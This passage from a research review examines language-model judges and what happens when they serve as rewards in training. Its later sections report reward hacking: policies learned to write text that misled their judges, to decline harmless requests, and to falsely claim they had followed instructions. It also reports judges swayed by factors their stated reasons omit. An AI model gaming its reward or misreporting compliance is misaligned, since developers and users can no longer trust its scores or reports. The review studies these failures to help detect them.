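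The three judges passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when given six hand-written criteria per system, but only 0% to 4% when given twelve criteria written by Opus, mainly because Opus's criteria required things the task hadn't, such as recommending a fix. Sonnet caught fewer flawed reports as hand-written criteria were removed. It caught all of them with six criteria, 74% with four and 52% with two, while still passing 96% of the correct reports.

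A fixed rule turned the yes-or-no answers into a verdict, so the judge couldn't find that a report failed a criterion and pass it anyway, as the RubricBench judge did with the planets. To see what happens without the rule, Asgari and colleagues also gave Sonnet the same criteria as a single paragraph and asked for one overall verdict. On the security reports this made almost no difference. On RAGTruth, where people had marked whether answers were faithful to their sources, it made a large one:

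| How Sonnet judged | Faithful answers passed |
| --- | --- |
| No criteria | 81% |
| Ten criteria, all of which must pass | 41% |
| The same ten criteria as a paragraph, one overall verdict | 75% |

One criterion forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it alone failed about half of the faithful answers to questions. People had accepted modest inferences. When Sonnet could weigh the criteria freely, it mostly overlooked such minor violations and so passed more of the answers that people considered faithful. EvalPlanner's judge also weighs its findings freely, so it can compensate for an overly strict plan, but its verdict is harder to predict from the plan.

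Safety judges are also sensitive to both meaning and wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. But moving the policy's exceptions to a different place, without changing what it allowed, still changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

These experiments supplied the judge with criteria. The equivalent test for EvalPlanner would replace the plan in a half-finished trace with one that favours the other answer, then let the judge continue. If the verdict rarely changed, the plan would have little effect on it.

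### Influences the reasons omit

Judges can also be swayed by things they don't mention. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as "old (1950)" for one and "new (2025)" for the other, and then swapped them. Six judges each assessed 100 pairs of explanations from the ELI5 forum and 100 pairs of creative texts.

When judging the explanations, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", but never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's preference shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and it didn't mention the date either. Qwen3-235B's verdicts shifted by about 30 points on both tasks, but it mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons when judging the explanations and only 5% when judging creative writing.

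Preferring a recent explanation can be reasonable, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but someone reading the judges' reasons wouldn't know that the date mattered. The judges in this study were older models, however, and the required output listed the choice before the reason. If they wrote in that order, their reasons came too late to influence the verdict. EvalPlanner writes its reasoning first, so its reasons could have more effect.

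There is some evidence that writing out reasoning first affects the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges that explained themselves before deciding with the same judges giving only a verdict. Most were less consistent without the explanation. This shows that writing something first helps, but not that the specific reasons given determine the verdict.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found another gap between what a model writes and what it computes. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a judge's internal activations, whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion met. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier scored 0.835 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the model's written yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.443. The comparison favours the classifier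 because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. Fine-tuning the model on such labels raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708, still well below the classifier's. These judges wrote no reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether verdicts follow plans.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Another way to test a judge's reasons is to compare them with those of people who reached the same verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices. A language model extracted the main points from each human explanation and each judge's critique, then measured their overlap. On 49 examples the team labelled by hand, this method distinguished sound critiques from flawed ones with 92% accuracy.

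When the verdict matched the human label, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Some of these critiques were false, and others were true but trivial. The same models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning on mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely than in a choice between two answers.

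Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human explanations from the same dataset into separate reasons. They asked 19 models for their five most important reasons and counted how many of the human reasons each model found. Even the best models found only about 40%. Two careful people wouldn't list identical reasons either, so 100% isn't a realistic target. Even so, OpenAI's o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the human reasons than o3, though the two models were about equally accurate.

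In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller model correctly preferred answer B. Like the human expert, o3 noted that answer A exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. The smaller model praised B for its emoji and for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, apparently without checking the length. A judge that relies on such a heading can accept an answer that exceeds the limit.

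Agreement on reasons is also low in medicine. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether answers to patients' questions left out important information. When a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinicians cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model cited missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

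This figure partly reflects how badly the models did at the task. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, they would have scored the complete one higher 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of their agreement with clinicians was therefore coincidence, so their reasons were unlikely to match the clinicians' reasons.

### Rewarding the reasons

Verdict-only training can make a judge's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges with GRPO in two ways, one with a reward for the verdict alone and the other with

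R = V · (1/M) · Σ_k P_k · m_k

Here V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and M is the number of human reasons. m_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose the verdict is right and there are four human reasons. A judge whose first and third reasons match earns (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth reasons match, it earns (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. The reward is therefore higher when the judge puts the important reasons first.

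| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward | Verdict and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reasons found, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons found, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

With the verdict reward, the judge went from citing specific evidence to praising the winner in general terms. This is consistent with having learned to choose first and justify the choice afterwards, though the judge may also have kept making comparisons and only stopped writing them out.

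Rewarding the reasons also made the judges more accurate. On JudgeBench, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1 with the combined reward and 70.0 with the verdict reward, while the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0 and 75.7, respectively. The improvement in the reasons themselves on HelpSteer3, the dataset the judges trained on, did not generalize fully. On creative writing, training with the combined reward gained only 1.4 points over the untrained model.

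The team also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them, so good reasons don't guarantee a matching verdict. EvalPlanner and J1 selected or rewarded traces mainly by their verdicts, so their judges' reasons could have deteriorated in the same way.

### Catching wrong verdicts

A readable trace can help people notice when the judge is wrong, but a wrong verdict often comes with a coherent argument. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, used a language model to identify which verdict each judge's reasons implied. When the judge disagreed with the human label, about 66% of its reasons still implied its own verdict. This figure is approximate, because human annotators agreed with the model's readings only 72% of the time. But someone who checked only whether the argument supported the verdict would probably miss most of the errors.

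The closest evidence on whether explanations help people is about AI advice in general rather than AI judges. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
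| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people reject wrong answers, rather than only persuading them to accept whatever the AI had chosen. People still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

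The benefit may be smaller for judges. A reader can check the logical steps in an LSAT explanation against the question. Some judges' claims are just as easy to check, such as the false count of the letter "p", but it is much harder to check a claim that one answer is clearer or more engaging.

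## Using trained judges as rewards for other models

A judge that does well on a benchmark's fixed pairs can still be a poor reward, because in policy training the answers change in response to the judge's scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Saha and colleagues tested EvalPlanner only on fixed pairs and left its use as a reward to future work, so evidence on how well trained judges work as rewards has to come from other judges.

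### How training finds a judge's errors

A judge might score ordinary answers accurately but give top marks to one kind of useless answer, which the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. Benchmark pairs would rarely include such an answer, so the judge's measured accuracy would hardly drop. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt under GRPO. If seven ordinary answers score 6 and the useless one scores 9, the useless answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. Training then makes the useless answer more probable, so it appears more often in later groups, and the reward keeps rising while quality falls, a failure known as reward hacking.

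Other errors do less damage, such as misjudging answers that the policy never writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which categorises imperfect rewards, argues that some errors even help.

*R-Align* (2026) used two judges with about equal scores on three benchmarks to train separate Qwen3-8B policies in the same way. One judge was Qwen3-14B, and the other was RRM-32B, which was trained to reason. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

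### Reasoning judges in policy training

The most controlled study of reasoning judges as rewards is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from Meta and Yale. The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen 3 judges on the scores it gave answers, from 0 to 9, and later used its scores to grade the policies. This let them see when a policy scored well with its own judge but not with gpt-oss-120b.

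The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the standard's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the standard's. A score of 7 where the standard gave 9 earns 0.95. This second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

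The team then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Their own judges gave most of them nearly perfect scores, while the standard's scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths the team tried.

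With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the standard's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But the team read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it no longer did what users asked. It declined harmless requests and added text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. The standard's prompt already included a warning about answers written to win high scores, and stronger warnings didn't help.

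The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on hard prompts, just below OpenAI's o3. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the standard on fixed answers and what happened to their policies. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

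| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Standard's scores for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the standard's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

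A judge's agreement with the standard on fixed answers didn't determine how well the policies trained with it scored. The 4B judge agreed less than either 14B judge did, yet its policies scored far higher.

The team concludes that access to the standard's reasoning is essential. This is probably because a judge that copies the reasoning also copies its blind spots, so text that misleads the judge misleads the standard too. A judge that develops its own reasoning has different weaknesses, and exploiting them doesn't raise a policy's score from the standard. If so, the high scores reflect how closely the judge resembles the standard rather than better answers from its policies.

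The rubrics' failure matters for any method based on plans. The standard wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the judge received it both during training and while scoring the policy. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained 14B judge, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 for a trained one. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, but this judge still had to score each answer without first working through it. The rubric also didn't show how the standard would respond to text unlike anything in its criteria.

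Longer reasoning helped, as measured by the standard. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote almost 1,000 did best. The reasoning judges needed as many machines as the policy training itself, and pairwise judging took about six times as long as pointwise judging.

### ReVeR, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM as rewards

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four judges. Two of them, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare answers in pairs. The other two are versions of ReVeR, one with its rubric writer before reinforcement learning and one with it after. ReVeR scores each answer separately and can run code. For DPO, the judge picked the best and worst of eight answers that Qwen had written before training. For GRPO, it assessed new answers throughout training.

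IFEval and MulDimIF test whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. On Arena-Hard, a judge compares the policy's answers with another model's, and "style control" adjusts the result for features such as length and formatting.

| Training and judge | IFEval, strict | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
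| DPO, Rubric-RM | 72.6 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 73.9 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| DPO, ReVeR after imitation | 77.1 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| DPO, ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 76.7 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, ReVeR after imitation | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| GRPO, ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

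Under GRPO, the Rubric-ARM policy gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard but lost 8.7 on IFEval. Most of the Arena-Hard gain disappears with style control. The policy had learned to endorse its own answers. Of its 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from 1.

The additions broke many of the instructions. A looser version of IFEval also accepts an answer that passes once its first line, last line or formatting is removed. By that measure the policy scored 75.4, slightly above its 74.5 before training. The extra lines don't explain all the failures, because the policy also failed 63% of MulDimIF's capitalisation rules, up from 4%.

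The same judge didn't cause this harm under DPO, where it chose only among answers from the untrained policy. Those answers rarely claimed to comply with the instructions, so training had few such claims to amplify. Under GRPO, the judge kept rewarding these claims as they became more common. ReVeR's judge can check a word limit by running a program, so a claim of compliance doesn't affect the count. ReVeR's policies made at most two such claims on IFEval. But ReVeR differs from Rubric-ARM in other ways too, and Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so it's unclear how much the code contributed.

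Judges can also be useful without any policy training. Liu and Wang had the untrained policy write 16 answers to each prompt and used ReVeR to pick one. This raised the average IFEval score by 9.8 points over a single answer, about two-thirds of what a perfect selector would have gained. The next-best judge achieved 41% of the possible gain.

### Scores, critiques and batches

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how a judge reports its findings. The medical and science training questions came with rubrics, so the judges only had to apply these. The researchers used GRPO to train two small policies with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each design choice.

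- **Scores or true/false verdicts.** Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 gave a better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B it did so in seven of eight.
- **Critique before or after the verdict.** Writing the verdict first and then a critique gave the best result in 12 of the 16 settings.
- **One criterion at a time or all together.** Judging all the criteria in one call saves computation but gave a better policy in only 6 of the 16 comparisons.

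Ten out of 16 could easily be chance, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. It is also odd that judges with no critique did best in only three settings. A critique that comes after the verdict can't influence it, so the verdicts should be about the same with or without one, apart from the effect of the prompt's wording.

The evidence is more consistent for the smaller judge. Policies trained with it did better in all eight comparisons when it gave its verdict before its critique, in one case scoring 34.6 instead of 30.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. These critiques were brief comments on a single criterion from a judge with no special training, so the result is weak evidence about a trained judge that works through a plan.

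Zhang and colleagues also used judges to select and improve answers from policies they didn't train. Picking the best of four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of feedback and revision raised scores by 1.1 to 22.8 points. However, the judges had the same rubrics as the final grader, which they would not have for an ordinary user's request.

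### Choosing and combining judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, they regraded most of the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family.

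| Judge used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained policy) | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, combined | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Scores varied by about 4 points depending on which of the five main candidates was the judge, as much as training with the weakest judge added. A more expensive judge was not necessarily better, since GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o-mini. Policies trained with these two judges lost the most under the independent grader, 5.1 and 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the policy trained with DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini evidently gave inflated scores to policies trained with it or with the closely related GPT-4o.

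Several judges also encouraged long answers. In a test that cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, 97% of answers from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as its judge reached the limit, and that policy scored below the untrained model. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward more than halved the length of its policy's answers without lowering the score.

Averaging two judges' ratings didn't help. Gemini and DeepSeek together gave a policy that scored 30.7, between their separate results. Liu and colleagues did better by using the judges' confidence and their disagreements. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability it gives to each rating. The combined rating is

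E = Σ_j c_j · E_j / Σ_j c_j, where c_j = 1 / (1 + Var_j)

E_j is judge j's average rating and Var_j is the variance of its ratings. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their averages are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the unweighted average of 3.5. If the two judges' averages differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points, the method replaces the answer's reward with the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from that answer.

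In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, this filtering mostly removed answers that GPT-4o-mini, a lenient judge, had overrated. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the excluded answers. For example, one rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer argued that overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

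The combined judge's 2.5-point lead is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest, because they cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. With Gemini and DeepSeek, excluding 2% of answers lowered the score on a smaller test from 31.4 to 27.3, while excluding 5% raised it to 33.0. This erratic pattern suggests that repeated runs could differ by several points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues did train five models per setting. The combined judge scored 41.2 and the best single judge 40.6, a difference that is not statistically significant. DeepSeek, one of the best single judges for medicine, gave the worst result on GPQA Diamond.

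### Which properties predicted better policies

Liu and Wang measured their judges' accuracy on fixed pairs, the fidelity of their rubrics, and the quality of the policies trained with the judges as rewards. The policy scores below are averages over four benchmarks. The untrained policy scored 53.9.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Plan fidelity (F1), chat | Plan fidelity (F1), instruction following | Policy, DPO | Policy, GRPO |
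| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 23.6 | 34.9 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR after imitation | 68.1 | 32.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Accuracy and fidelity both correctly predict that ReVeR is the better reward. Under DPO, the policies rank in the same order as their judges do on plan fidelity, though two of the gaps are half a point or less. Neither measure predicts the GRPO result for Rubric-ARM, which beats Rubric-RM on both but produces the only policy that is worse than before training.

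In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on individual criteria was also a poor guide to how well a judge trains other models. In all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, scores from 0 to 10 agreed less with the reference judgements than true/false verdicts did, but the scores usually trained better policies. Critiques also supported true/false verdicts more consistently than they supported scores, so that measure too favoured the format that usually trained worse policies.

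Stability predicted a judge's usefulness somewhat better. Scores varied less than true/false verdicts when the team repeated a judgement or changed how strict the judge should be. This is partly because their measure counts a change from 7 to 8 as a small disagreement and a change from true to false as a complete one. Judging all the criteria together made verdicts less repeatable and tended to produce worse policies. However, judges that wrote no critique were the most repeatable but rarely the most useful.

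Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of scores to their finer distinctions, which left fewer prompts where all eight answers tied and gave GRPO no training signal. This makes sense, but fewer ties don't guarantee a better policy. In one medical setting, GPT-OSS-20B gave all eight answers the same reward on 39% of prompts when it wrote no critique and on 6% when it wrote one first, but the policies trained with these two kinds of reward scored almost the same on both medical tests.

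The worst failures came from answers that exploited the judge, which benchmarks of fixed answer pairs don't test for. Developers can look for such answers during training by having a judge from another model family grade the policy's output or, where possible, by checking it with a program. A second judge is the weaker safeguard. IFEval's programmatic checks showed that the Rubric-ARM policy was exploiting its judge, but Arena-Hard's judge gave that policy the highest score of all. GPT-4.1 also accepted misleading answers that a policy had learned to write for a much smaller Qwen judge.
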